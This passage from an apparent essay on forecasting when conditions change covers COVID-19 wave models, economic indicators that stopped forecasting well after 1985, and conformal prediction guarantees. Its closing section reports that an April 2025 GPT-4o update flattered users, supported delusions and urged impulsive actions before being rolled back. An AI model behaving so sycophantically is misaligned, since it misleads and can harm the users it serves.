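The most important features for BA.1 included life expectancy, longitude, deaths from heart disease and the time since the previous peak. For BA.2, the most important was the genetic distance between the new variant and those already circulating in the country. The two waves shared none of their top features, although population density and income per head were informative in both. Molan and colleagues suggest that unequal access to vaccines shaped the BA.1 wave, and that immunity from that wave made genetic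 differences matter more for BA.2.

They warn against naively using models trained on past waves to predict future ones, but they did not test how well such predictions work. They scored each model only on its own wave, leaving out one country at a time. They had both models and the same countries, so they could have applied the BA.1 model to BA.2. With 43 countries and 46 features, some of the change in the rankings may be due to chance.

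The models' accuracy was modest even within each wave. The BA.2 model correctly predicted whether the wave would be larger or smaller than the last in 80% of countries, but BA.2 was clearly smaller than BA.1 in 33 of the 43, so always predicting "smaller" would have been right in at least 77%. In a separate analysis of 25 richer countries, the BA.1 model was right every time, but always predicting "larger" would have been too, because the BA.1 wave was larger than the previous one in all 25.

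### A Hong Kong model with further training

The Hong Kong group's study of emergency department waits did move a model between periods. Leung and colleagues tried to forecast days when the published waiting time at one hospital exceeded four hours for at least 70% of the day. They trained a network on data from 22 May to 23 December 2021, the quiet period between waves 4 and 5, and transferred it to waves 1–4 and to wave 5. The transferred model reached an AUC of .92, while models trained only on the target periods scored below .70, the paper's minimum for acceptable performance.

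Leung and colleagues fine-tuned the transferred model. They started with the weights that the network had learned between the waves and continued training on data from the target period. The .92 therefore measures a model that had already learned from the conditions in which they tested it.

The linear example from the first section, in which the true slope falls from 1 to 0.2 and the frozen model's error rises to 0.89, shows how much this can hide. Suppose that each step of fine-tuning halves the distance between the model's slope and the true one. After five steps the slope is

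$$0.2 + \frac{0.8}{2^5} = 0.225,$$

and the error is 0.025² + 0.25 ≈ 0.251, almost the lowest possible. Had the old slope been −1, five steps would have brought the error down to about 0.251 as well. A good score after fine-tuning is therefore compatible with an old model that was excellent, useless or worse than useless under the new conditions.

The study supports the view that the old weights were a good starting point. Models trained from scratch on the same target periods did much worse, so the network had probably learned something that stayed useful from one wave to the next, such as how to combine a building's features with the recent history of waiting times. A hospital with only a few weeks of data from a new wave could benefit from starting with the old weights, but it would still need those weeks of data. The study does not show how the old model would have performed while the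 hospital was collecting them.

The AUC of .92 is hard to interpret even as evidence about adaptation. Waves 1–4 came before the training period, so only the transfer to wave 5 runs forward in time. Leung and colleagues do not report a separate AUC for that transfer, nor do they say which days of wave 5 they used for fine-tuning and which for scoring, or whether they kept the days in order.

The researchers also transferred models from the other periods, and the one trained between the waves did best. They had expected this because long waits were most common in that period. However, a forecaster in December 2021 could not have compared the models on a wave that had barely begun.

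Leung and colleagues could run a frozen test without collecting new data. They would keep the network's weights as they stood on 23 December 2021, give it each new day's waiting times and case counts, and score its forecasts through July 2022. Comparing those scores with the fine-tuned model's scores on the same days would show how much of the .92 came from the original training and how much from the fine-tuning.

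### Whether earlier scores gave any warning

Only the Brazilian and American studies report a frozen model's AUC on both sides of a change.

| Frozen models | AUC in the training period | Change in AUC later |
|---|---|---|
| Death, Brazil | .937 to .957 | −.015 to +.002 |
| Infection, Brazil | .594 to .641 | −.034 to +.007 |
| High-risk counties, United States | .680 to .776 | −.193 to −.085 |

In Brazil, the earlier scores were a good guide to how well the models would hold up. The models that began with an AUC near .95 kept almost all of it, and most of those that began near .6 lost a little of their small advantage over guessing. In the American study, the earlier scores were misleading. The random forest scored highest in spring 2020 and lost the most, .193, while population density scored lowest and lost the least, .068. Of the other two models, the one that scored higher also lost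 more. All four models faced the same change, so they count as only one case, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. A flexible model can score well by learning many details of one period, and its score can fall further if those details do not carry over.

The hospital admission models from Southampton and Western Australia show the same difficulty. Their earlier AUCs were almost identical, but the Southampton model's fell within weeks of the pandemic's start, while the Western Australian model's held up for six years.

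## Economic indicators that forecast well before 1985 and poorly after

Each of the health studies covers a few models and one or two changes in conditions, too few to show how often forecasts that succeed in one period also succeed in the next. Stock and Watson (2003) ran a much larger test in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*. They measured the accuracy of hundreds of forecasts of growth and inflation in seven rich countries for 1971–84, then did the same for forecasts from the same indicators for 1985–99. An indicator's accuracy before 1985 was almost no guide to its accuracy afterwards.

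### How the indicators were scored

Stock and Watson collected quarterly data covering 1959 to 1999 for Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The data included interest rates, share prices, exchange rates, the price of gold, unemployment and the money supply. They used some series in several forms, such as the level of an interest rate and its change from the previous quarter, which gave up to 73 candidate predictors per country. Most were asset prices, which ought to make good predictors because investors set them based on what they expect to happen.

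They tested the candidates one at a time. To forecast growth over the next four quarters, for example, a linear model used recent values of one indicator together with recent growth. Stock and Watson moved the forecast origin forward a quarter at a time and refitted the model on all the earlier data, so this was forward chaining with an expanding window. Their benchmark forecast was an autoregression, a linear model that uses only the outcome's own recent values. Each indicator's score was its relative mean squared forecast error,

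$$\text{relative MSFE} = \frac{\sum_t (y_{t+h} - \hat{y}^{\,\text{indicator}}_{t+h})^2}{\sum_t (y_{t+h} - \hat{y}^{\,\text{benchmark}}_{t+h})^2},$$

where $y_{t+h}$ is the outcome $h$ quarters after the origin $t$. A score of 0.8 means that adding the indicator cut the squared error by 20%. A useless indicator tends to score slightly above 1, because the model has to estimate extra coefficients from limited data and the estimates are never exactly zero.

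### The American term spread

The term spread is the interest rate on long-term government bonds minus the overnight rate. When a central bank tightens monetary policy, overnight rates rise towards long-term rates or above them, and the economy usually slows. In the late 1980s several groups of economists independently found that the spread predicted American growth.

Forecasts of US GDP growth that used the term spread had less than half the benchmark's squared error in 1971–84 but two and a half times the benchmark's in 1985–99.

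| US GDP growth, four quarters ahead | 1971–84 | 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative MSFE of the term spread | 0.48 | 2.51 |
| Typical error of the benchmark (percentage points) | 3.19 | 1.31 |
| Typical error with the term spread (percentage points) | 2.21 | 2.08 |

The last row follows from the other two, since the typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. It shows that the term spread forecasts did not become less accurate in absolute terms. The benchmark became much more accurate because American growth was far steadier after the mid-1980s, and the term spread forecasts did not improve with it. A forward-chaining test that ended in 1984 would have given a fair estimate of the term spread's later error but led to the wrong decision about whether to use it.

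Refitting the models every quarter did not prevent their forecasts from getting worse after 1985, because a model refitted in 1990 still drew most of its data from before 1985. Fitting to a shorter window of recent data drops the old conditions sooner, but Stock and Watson report that it often increases the error in postwar American data because it also leaves less data to fit.

Stock and Watson think the spread mainly measures how tight monetary policy is, so it predicts the slowdowns that central banks cause. On their reading, it correctly signalled slower growth in 1989 but could not predict the 1990 recession, which followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The spread did turn negative before the 2001 recession, but the model's forecast of growth over four quarters fell only from 3.3% to 1.9%, far from a recession.

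### Success before and after 1985

The term spread could be an unlucky example, so Stock and Watson counted how often each asset price beat the benchmark in each period. The table covers 211 forecasts of inflation and 211 of output, all four quarters ahead.

| Beat the benchmark in | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both periods | 6% | 10% |
| 1971–84 only | 18% | 21% |
| 1985–99 only | 29% | 16% |
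| Neither period | 46% | 53% |

For inflation, 25% of the forecasts beat the benchmark in 1971–84 and 36% did so in 1985–99. If success in the two periods were independent, 9% (0.25 × 0.36) would have beaten it in both, but 6% did. For output, the same calculation gives 8%, and the actual figure was 10%.

The table also shows that choosing inflation indicators with a good record up to 1984 would have worked less well than choosing those with a poor one. About a quarter of the inflation forecasts that had beaten the benchmark by then beat it again afterward, compared with nearly 40% of those that had failed. For output, a good record helped a little. About 32% of the forecasts that had beaten the benchmark did so again, compared with about 23% of the rest.

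The size of an indicator's advantage did not persist either. Indicators with better scores in the early period tended to have slightly worse scores in the later one. The correlation between the logarithms of the scores in the two periods was −0.22 for inflation and −0.21 for output.

Statistical significance was no better a guide. Economists often choose indicators with a Granger causality test, which checks whether an indicator's past values improve the model's fit beyond what the outcome's own past provides. Over the full sample, 40% of all indicators passed this test for inflation, but only 9% beat the benchmark in both periods at a horizon of two quarters. Indicators that passed the test were no more likely than the others to beat the benchmark in both periods.

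Stock and Watson note only that splitting the data at 1985 gives two periods of equal length for the four-quarter forecasts. They had not identified a break in these relations at that date. Some relations may have changed in the middle of a period. That period's score would then average good and bad years, so the split would probably understate how much the indicator's performance varied.

### Whether chance explains the reversals

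Fourteen or fifteen years contain only a few recessions, so an indicator could do well in one period and badly in the other by luck. Stock and Watson tested this with a simulation. They took 788 combinations of indicator, country and outcome with complete data and fitted a model to each over the whole sample. They then used these models to generate artificial data in which every relation stayed constant, and scored forecasts on it as they had on the real data.

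Scores changed much less between the two periods in the artificial histories than in the real data. If luck explained the reversals, the changes should have been about the same size. The middle half of the changes spanned 0.12 in the artificial histories and 0.34 in the real data, and the middle 80% spanned 0.27 and 1.00.

The simulation makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not show what changed, because it held both the relations and the size of economic shocks constant. Shocks became smaller in the 1980s, which alone could have changed the scores, since forecast performance can change while a model's coefficients stay the same, as Rossi argues. Many of the relations appear to have changed too. A test for constant coefficients rejected stability for 78% of the relations between asset prices and inflation and 71% of those between asset prices and output.

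### Measures of economic activity

Measures of economic activity predicted inflation more dependably. When factories run near capacity and few people are out of work, firms can raise prices and workers can ask for more pay. American industry's rate of capacity use scored 0.74 for inflation in 1971–84 and 0.80 in 1985–99. The unemployment gap, the difference between unemployment and its trend, beat the benchmark in both periods in Canada (0.92 and 0.76) and Germany (0.83 and 0.96).

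The unemployment gap scored 0.75 in the United States before 1985 and 1.02 afterwards, and in some other countries capacity use scored above 2. After 1985, simply forecasting that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the last year did as well as American capacity use. That rule scored 0.79, compared with 1.19 before 1985. *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (2026) notes that later research has cast doubt on whether forecasts based on economic activity do better than other methods.

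*Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) provides a more recent test. It proposes a new estimate of the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustain, and evaluates the estimate's inflation forecasts separately for 2015–2019 and 2022–2024. In both periods, the new estimate forecast headline inflation better than every alternative measure of the gap. But these comparisons don't show whether any of the measures beat a simple benchmark, and they leave out 2020 and 2021, the first two years of the pandemic.

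### Combining forecasts

Stock and Watson found that averaging was a more reliable remedy. At each date, they dropped the highest and lowest of the individual indicators' forecasts and took the mean of the rest. For consumer price inflation, this combined forecast beat the benchmark in 41 of 42 combinations of country, horizon and period, and tied with it in the other. For inflation measured by the prices of everything in GDP, it beat the benchmark in 35 of 39, and its worst score was 1.04.

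The combined forecast did not always keep its advantage. For American GDP growth four quarters ahead, the average of the asset-price forecasts scored 0.76 before 1985 and 1.01 afterwards. In the later period it was only about as accurate as the benchmark, but the term spread alone did much worse, scoring 2.51.

Averaging helps when the forecasts go wrong separately. Suppose that $M$ forecasts each have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

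$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

Averaging ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.2 reduces the variance by 72%. With a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is only 9%, and adding more forecasts hardly helps. Stock and Watson infer that the indicators mostly failed at different times and for different reasons. Consistent with this, when they added the term spread to every model of output growth, all the American models did badly after 1985, and averaging them helped less. Combining forecasts therefore offers little protection against a change that affects all of them at once.

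### Judging forecasts period by period

The *fluctuation test* puts into practice Rossi's advice to judge forecasts period by period, or locally in time. The analyst calculates the difference between two forecasts' squared errors at each date, averages it over a window of $m$ dates, and moves the window through the sample. With $\bar{d}_t$ as the average difference in the window centred on date $t$ and $\hat\sigma$ as an estimate of its variability, the statistic is

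$$F_t = \sqrt{m}\,\frac{\bar{d}_t}{\hat\sigma}.$$

The analyst then compares the largest absolute value with a critical value. This critical value must be higher than in an ordinary test, because searching many windows makes it more likely that a large difference will appear by chance.

One of Rossi's examples is the pound-dollar exchange rate. Over the whole sample, a forecast based on the gap between British and American interest rates had a slightly larger mean squared error than a forecast of no change (0.0249 against 0.0245). The fluctuation test showed that the interest-rate forecast was better in the mid-1980s and then lost its advantage.

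A similar test found bias in inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and by the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of American economists. The conventional test had found none (p = 0.81 and 0.80). Both sets of forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for long periods afterwards, so the errors cancelled out on average.

Even the local tests can fail when a disturbance is very short. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) compared the survey's estimates of current-quarter growth in American GDP, measured in current prices, with a naive forecast of zero growth. From 2000 to 2019, the survey was significantly more accurate, with a test statistic of −7.27 against a threshold of ±2.03. In the first three quarters of 2020, the survey tracked the collapse and rebound in GDP during the pandemic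 well, while the naive forecast did very badly. Adding those quarters increased the survey's average advantage but shrank the statistic to −1.92, which is not significant.

This happens because one enormous difference increases the estimated variability as fast as the average. If $T$ differences are all zero except for one of size $D$, their average is $D/T$. Their standard deviation is about $D/\sqrt{T}$, so the standard error of the average is also about $D/T$. The test statistic is therefore close to 1 however large $D$ is. Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving quarters with such large differences out of the main comparison and testing them separately.

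Tests for *forecast breakdown* compare a model's new errors with its own past errors instead of with a rival's. Rossi defines the surprise loss as a forecast's squared error minus the model's average squared error on the data used to fit it. In the earlier example, where the slope falls from 1 to 0.2, the frozen model's expected surprise loss is 0.89 − 0.25 = 0.64. If the average surprise loss is clearly above zero, the forecast has broken down. A breakdown does not prove that conditions have changed, because a model that has fitted random quirks in its training data will also do worse on new data. Such a test might also have missed the decline of the American term spread, whose typical error was about the same before and after 1985 even though its forecasts had fallen far behind the benchmark.

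### The inflation of 2021

All these tests need outcomes from after the change. In December 2020 the inflation figures still came from the calm period, so no such test could have flagged the coming surge, although other warning signs, such as rising commodity prices, were already visible. American consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.93% in 2021. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) reports that predictions from the Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89% over its four rounds that year, and that the Blue Chip consensus was 3.37%. Both figures combine many forecasts, but combining did not help because nearly all the forecasters made the same mistake.

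Stevanović blames the data used to fit forecasting models more than the choice of model. A simple model of monthly inflation, fitted to data from 1960 to 2020, forecast a rate of around 3.5% throughout 2021. Most of its data came from calm periods, especially the decades of low and steady inflation after the mid-1980s. When Stevanović refitted the same model to data from only 1973 to 1980, it followed the 2021 figures much more closely. Another version kept the original model but added to its forecasts the errors that such a model had made in forecasting the twelve months from February 1978. Its average forecast of 6.83% was almost exactly right.

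This is the opposite of a sliding window, which would have discarded the 1970s first. But the 6.83% partly reflects hindsight, because Stevanović chose the months from 1978 for their resemblance to conditions in early 2021, after the forecasts' origin in December 2020. The general comparison with the 1970s has better evidence behind it. An index of supply-chain pressure was already four standard deviations above its average in December 2020, and Stevanović used the comparison in May 2021 to produce forecasts far above any others at the time. A version of the model that automatically gave more weight to months with similar oil-price growth also improved on the original.

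All this evidence comes from one episode in which inflation surged. In a year when the original forecast of about 3.5% was right, the same correction would have made it more than three points too high. The method works only if the forecaster correctly judges which past period the coming year will resemble.

The indicators that forecast well changed again after the pandemic. *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak* (2026) reports that before COVID-19 its method relied most on term spreads and credit spreads to forecast GDP growth and unemployment, and that its selection shifted afterwards. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) compares a forecast built from detailed price data with one based only on past inflation. The detailed data gave better forecasts only after 2020. Both forecasts missed the rise in 2021 and 2022, but the one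 with detailed data better predicted the gradual decline in 2023 and 2024. Once inflation had stabilised, the simpler forecast began to be more accurate again.

How quickly a forecaster should react to a large error depends on whether the change that caused it lasts. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) builds ranges around the International Monetary Fund's forecasts with a method that responds slowly to unusual years. In 2020–2023, its ranges for GDP growth beat the benchmarks at three of four horizons, because the extreme error of 2020 was soon followed by moderate ones. Its ranges for inflation did worse than the benchmarks at every horizon except the shortest, because the ranges were already narrow and the large errors continued.

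## What can be guaranteed when conditions may change

Combining economic forecasts usually reduced their errors, but it put no limit on how large the errors could become the next time conditions changed. A forecaster who wants such a limit can assume that conditions will change only by a limited amount, correct the forecasts as outcomes arrive, or test them on changes chosen in advance. Each of these can justify a claim about future error, but a weaker one than most users of a forecast would like.

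### Assuming a limit on the change

The most direct guarantee starts from a number for how far the new conditions may lie from the old ones. A common choice is the total variation distance. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, define it as

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|,$$

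the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event $A$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Suppose that days above 40°C make up 5% of the old data and 35% of the new, while all other days become rarer in equal proportion. No event changes its probability by more than 30 percentage points, so the distance is 0.3.

For any loss $L$ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one, it follows that

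$$E_{\text{after}}[L] \le E_{\text{before}}[L] + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

The limit holds because "the forecast is wrong" is an event, so its probability cannot change by more than the largest change for any event. For losses between 0 and 1, the same argument applies to the event that the loss exceeds a given threshold, and averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the same limit for the average loss. If the distance is 0.3, a model with an error rate of 5% could be wrong up to 35% of the time. A model that failed on every day above 40°C and on no others would reach that limit.

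The bound covers both covariate shift and concept shift, as long as $P$ and $Q$ describe inputs and outcomes together. In the linear example, the true slope falls from 1 to 0.2. The bound does not apply to squared error, which has no upper limit, but it does apply to the share of forecasts that are off by more than 1. For the frozen model, this share rises from 4.6% to 28.9%. The distance between the old and new distributions is 0.43, so the bound allows the share to reach almost 48%, well above the actual 28.9%.

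That calculation used complete knowledge of both distributions. A real forecaster has records from the old distribution and none from the new one, so the 0.3 or the 0.43 has to be assumed. Only changes in the distribution of the loss matter, but restricting the distance to those changes does not remove the need for an assumption. For a loss of 0 or 1, the total variation distance between old and new losses equals the change in the error rate, which is what the forecaster wanted to know.

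The allowance also grows with time. If conditions can change by at most 0.01 a month, they can change by up to 0.12 in a year, so an error rate of 5% could rise to 17%.

### Intervals that respond to their misses

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated frequency, such as 90%. Conformal prediction builds one from past errors. In a simple version, the forecaster measures the size of the model's errors on records left out of training and finds the value that 90% of those errors stay below. If that value is 3 kilowatt-hours and tomorrow's forecast is 23, the interval runs from 20 to 26.

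With a small correction for sample size, the interval contains the next outcome at least 90% of the time, whichever model is used. This guarantee requires the old and new records to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A regime change violates this requirement because the large errors then tend to come last.

The forecaster could widen the intervals in advance to allow for a change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe a method by Cauchois and colleagues that does this by assuming a maximum distance between the old and new distributions. If that distance is measured by total variation and is at most 0.06, the forecaster needs intervals that miss only 4% of outcomes under the old conditions to ensure that they miss at most 10% under the new ones. At a distance of 0.1, the bound requires intervals that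 never miss under the old conditions, and for many outcomes such intervals would be infinitely wide. Gibbs and Candès point out that a forecaster using this method has no data from which to estimate the size of the shift.

Their own method, adaptive conformal inference, learns from the misses as they happen. It keeps a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, which starts at or near the target rate $\alpha$ and changes after every forecast:

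1. The forecaster issues an interval wide enough to have missed only a share $\alpha_t$ of the past outcomes used for comparison.
2. The outcome arrives. The forecaster records $\text{err}_t = 1$ if it fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside.
3. The working rate becomes $\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.

With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and widens the next interval, while each hit raises the rate by 0.001 and narrows the next interval slightly. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working rate holds steady only if about one forecast in ten misses.

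Let $r_T$ be the share of the first $T$ forecasts that miss, and let $m$ be the larger of $\alpha_1$ and $1-\alpha_1$. Gibbs and Candès prove that

$$|r_T - \alpha| \le \frac{m + \gamma}{\gamma\,T}.$$

If the working rate also starts at 0.1, then $m$ is 0.9, and the bound after 1,000 forecasts is (0.9 + 0.01) / (0.01 × 1,000) = 0.091. The average miss rate is therefore within 0.091 of the target, whatever the data.

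The proof starts by bounding the working rate. When the rate falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so the rate has to rise. When it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the rate has to fall. The rate therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Since it changes only in response to hits and misses, this bound also limits how far the number of misses can stray from the target.

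The same calculation puts a tighter limit on excess misses, which matter more than too few. The working rate can fall by at most 0.11, from 0.1 to −0.01, so there can be at most 11 misses beyond the expected 100. The miss rate over 1,000 forecasts is therefore between 0.9% and 11.1%.

Gibbs and Candès tried the method on daily stock market volatility, with a step size of 0.005. Intervals with a fixed miss rate failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage. But Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over windows of 500 trading days, about two years, so twelve extra misses in a row would change the average by only 2.4 percentage points.

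### What the long-run average leaves open

The update can only be made if each outcome is known before the next forecast. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes as an open problem. For example, a lender who waits years to see whether borrowers repay could not use the method as it stands.

The guarantee also does not limit how the misses are spread over time. If conditions change when the working rate is 0.1, twelve forecasts in a row can miss before the rate falls below 0 and the interval becomes infinite. After a long run of hits the rate is higher, so even more forecasts can miss in a row. In the extreme case, 890 hits followed by 110 misses would satisfy the bound, with an average miss rate of 11%.

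A typical break does less harm but takes a while to correct. In the slope example, the 90% interval before the change is the forecast plus or minus 0.82. Immediately after the change, 38% of outcomes fall outside that interval. If the method keeps comparing outcomes with errors from before the change, the working rate takes about 40 forecasts to fall to 0.02, and about 22% of outcomes still fall outside the method's interval at that point.

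A larger step size speeds up the correction. Raising it to 0.05 shrinks the guaranteed margin over 1,000 forecasts from 0.091 to 0.019, but three misses in a row are then enough to make the next interval infinite. An infinite interval counts as a success under the guarantee, even though it gives the user no useful information.

Liang and colleagues show that a forecaster can reach a target for average coverage exactly with intervals that contain either every possible value or none. For a 90% target, this could mean nine intervals that contain every value followed by one that contains none. Average coverage is then exactly 90%, but coverage on each occasion is either 100% or 0%. It differs from the target by 10 points nine times and by 90 points once, an average gap of 18 points.

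Intervals can also widen because the model has become less accurate. In the slope example, the frozen model's interval has to grow from ±0.82 to ±1.55 to regain 90% coverage. Refitting the model to the new slope would bring it back to ±0.82. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) notes that most work on these methods adjusts the width and takes the underlying model as given.

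### Advances since the first method

Gibbs and Candès addressed the choice of step size in a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), whose method runs several step sizes in parallel and favours those that have done well recently. This gives some control over coverage within shorter stretches of time, and the method adapted well in tests on market volatility and COVID-19 case counts. The paper also reports a criticism by Bastani and colleagues that the original method could reach its average coverage with intervals that are alternately too wide and too narrow.

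Much of the work in 2026 tries to get closer to correct coverage at each forecast. Liang and colleagues add up the size of the gap between actual and target coverage at every date, so that errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. Their method tracks recent hits and misses and restarts its estimate of the width when coverage strays too far from the target. If conditions change abruptly $N$ times in $T$ forecasts, the total gap grows roughly like $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, and they prove that no method of the same type can do much better.

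This stronger result again requires assumptions about the data. The observations must be independent, which successive days or months often are not. The theorem also uses a very high threshold for declaring a change. With a 90% target, the detector could not declare a change after fewer than 986 consecutive misses. A user who wants an earlier alarm has to lower the threshold, and the theorem as stated then no longer applies.

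Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out what is lost by enforcing a strict long-run guarantee when conditions do *not* change. Over 10,000 forecasts, the number of misses from perfect 90% intervals typically differs from the expected 1,000 by about 30. A rule that keeps the count closer than this has to alter intervals that were already right.

Suppose the rule requires the average miss rate to stay within $\kappa T^{-\beta}$ of the target, where $\kappa$ is a constant and a larger $\beta$ means a stricter rule. Gui and colleagues prove that the best achievable total gap in coverage grows like $\sqrt{T}$ for $\beta$ up to 1/2, the same rate as with no rule, and like $T^\beta$ for stricter rules. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size satisfies the strictest rule, $\beta = 1$, so its intervals keep fluctuating no matter how stable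 the data are.

The alternative from Gui and colleagues uses ordinary conformal intervals until one more miss could break the rule, and then issues an interval that contains every value. If one more hit could break the rule, it issues an empty interval. This achieves the best possible rate, but occasionally gives the user an interval that is useless by design. They leave open how to keep intervals informative while conditions drift.

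Two other papers address interval width and missing outcomes. In simulations with an abrupt change, *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that adaptive conformal inference restored coverage mainly by widening all its intervals. The paper's own method adjusts the width to each forecast's inputs, and it restored coverage with substantially narrower intervals. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends online conformal prediction to forecasters who receive only partial feedback on outcomes. All of these methods still need some feedback from the new conditions.

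### Tests with a change built in

A forecaster can also measure the effect of a particular change by including it in the test. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, did this with Airbnb booking data. The outcome was the share of bookings in each of ten categories, based on whether they were made less than one month ahead, one month ahead, two months ahead and so on. When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, customers began to book much later, and the shares shifted over several months.

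Katz compared three models. The baseline made no special adjustment for the break. A second model added an immediate, permanent step in March 2020. The "intervention" model estimated the direction and size of the shift and let it build up along an S-shaped curve. Katz refitted each model at 28 origins, seven in each of four world regions, to forecast the months from July 2020 to January 2021. A second test used the lengths of guests' stays in three regions. The table gives the share of outcomes that fell inside nominal 80% intervals.

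| Test | Baseline | Immediate step | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking times, 1 month ahead (28 origins) | 53.6% | 66.1% | 79.6% |
| Booking times, 3 months ahead (20 origins) | 39.0% | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| Booking times, 6 months ahead (8 origins) | 43.8% | 56.3% | 75.0% |
| Lengths of stay, 1 month ahead (21 origins) | 66.7% | 83.0% | 85.7% |

The baseline's intervals missed more than twice as often as their stated rate, even though the model had been refitted on several months of pandemic data. The intervention model's intervals missed at almost exactly the stated rate one month ahead, but Katz gave that model the date of the break, and all 28 forecast origins came after it. The test shows how to forecast while a known change is still taking effect. It cannot show how any of the models would have done in February 2020, and all its forecasts come from one pandemic.

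The intervention model also assumes that the shift continues in one direction. Stays of 28 nights or more became much more common in 2020 and then partly fell back. On the lengths of stay, the simple step had slightly better coverage and smaller errors overall. Katz also tested the assumption in simulations. The model's 80% intervals contained the underlying average shares 79.4% of the time when the shift was permanent, 75.9% when half of it reversed and 72.9% when four-fifths did. Users can estimate from these figures roughly how much coverage they would lose if the assumption were wrong.

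Real data contain only one history, so the effect of a break is hard to separate from everything else that happened. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating artificial series in pairs. The two series in each pair were identical up to a chosen month, when one had a location break (a permanent shift in level) of three times the typical standard deviation. The task was to forecast the last 18 months of 300 monthly series, each with 144 observations, and the experiment was repeated five times.

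The three methods use history differently. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS fits a smoothing model to the whole history. NHITS is a neural network that here received only the last 18 observations. The table shows each method's error as a multiple of the seasonal naive method's average error on the earlier data.

| Position of the level shift | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
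|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.012 | 0.807 | 0.716 |
| 72 months before the forecast | 1.012 | 0.877 | 0.721 |
| 18 months before | 1.012 | 0.885 | 1.050 |
| 6 months before | 2.152 | 0.957 | 2.109 |
| 1 month before | 2.632 | 2.248 | 2.619 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | 2.152 | 2.087 | 2.049 |

The neural network was the most accurate when there was no shift, but its error almost tripled when a shift occurred six months before the forecast, while that of AutoETS rose by less than a fifth. An old shift hardly affected the network, because its input no longer included the earlier level, but it left AutoETS with a slightly higher error. A tester who knew only the first row would choose the network, which would be the wrong choice if a shift had occurred six months before the forecast.

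When the shift came after the forecast had been made, all three methods failed by similar amounts, so choosing a different one would not have helped much. The history up to the forecast was the same whether or not a shift followed, so each method made the same forecast in both cases.

Sprangers and colleagues work for Nixtla, the company that develops the software, and they tested one size of shift on one type of series. Their results give $\Delta$, the difference a change makes to the error, for six specified changes. Someone still has to choose which changes to test, and $\Delta$ remains unknown for any change that nobody thought of.

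### Stating the conditions

A guarantee should include an error rate, the conditions under which it holds, and a result that would invalidate it. For a forecast of household electricity use, it might read: "About 10% of outcomes will fall outside these intervals as long as the relationship between electricity use and temperature stays the same as in the test data. This guarantee no longer applies if 11 or more outcomes in a block of 50 forecasts fall outside their intervals."

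The threshold is eleven because, if each forecast has an independent 10% chance of missing, a block of 50 will contain eleven or more misses less than 1% of the time. After the slope change in the running example, 38% of forecasts would miss, and the first full block would trigger the cancellation more than 99% of the time. By then, however, the user would already have had about 19 misses, so the rule protects only later decisions.

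What to monitor depends on the method. Adaptive conformal inference pushes the miss rate back towards its target, so the number of misses may look acceptable even when the intervals have become too wide to be useful. Its user should set a maximum width instead. An assumed limit on total variation distance can be shown to be false before any outcomes arrive. For example, if a forecaster assumes a distance of at most 0.3 and the share of hot days rises by 40 percentage points, the assumption is false. Stable weather would not prove it true, because the relation between temperature and use could still have changed.

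The conditions attached to a forecast can also depend on information from outside its data. A forecast of COVID-19 cases in Hong Kong's towers, tested while the BA.2 variant was dominant, could have come with the condition that no other variant reached 10% of cases. BA.5 reached about that level in early August 2022, weeks before it made up most local samples.

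## Chatbot releases compared with behaviour in use

When an AI company releases a chatbot, it relies on a forecast that the model will behave in use much as it did in tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in its tests, then began withdrawing it four days later. In 2026 OpenAI researchers published a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave, and compared the forecasts with the rates they observed after release.

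### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out the update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised almost any idea and supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

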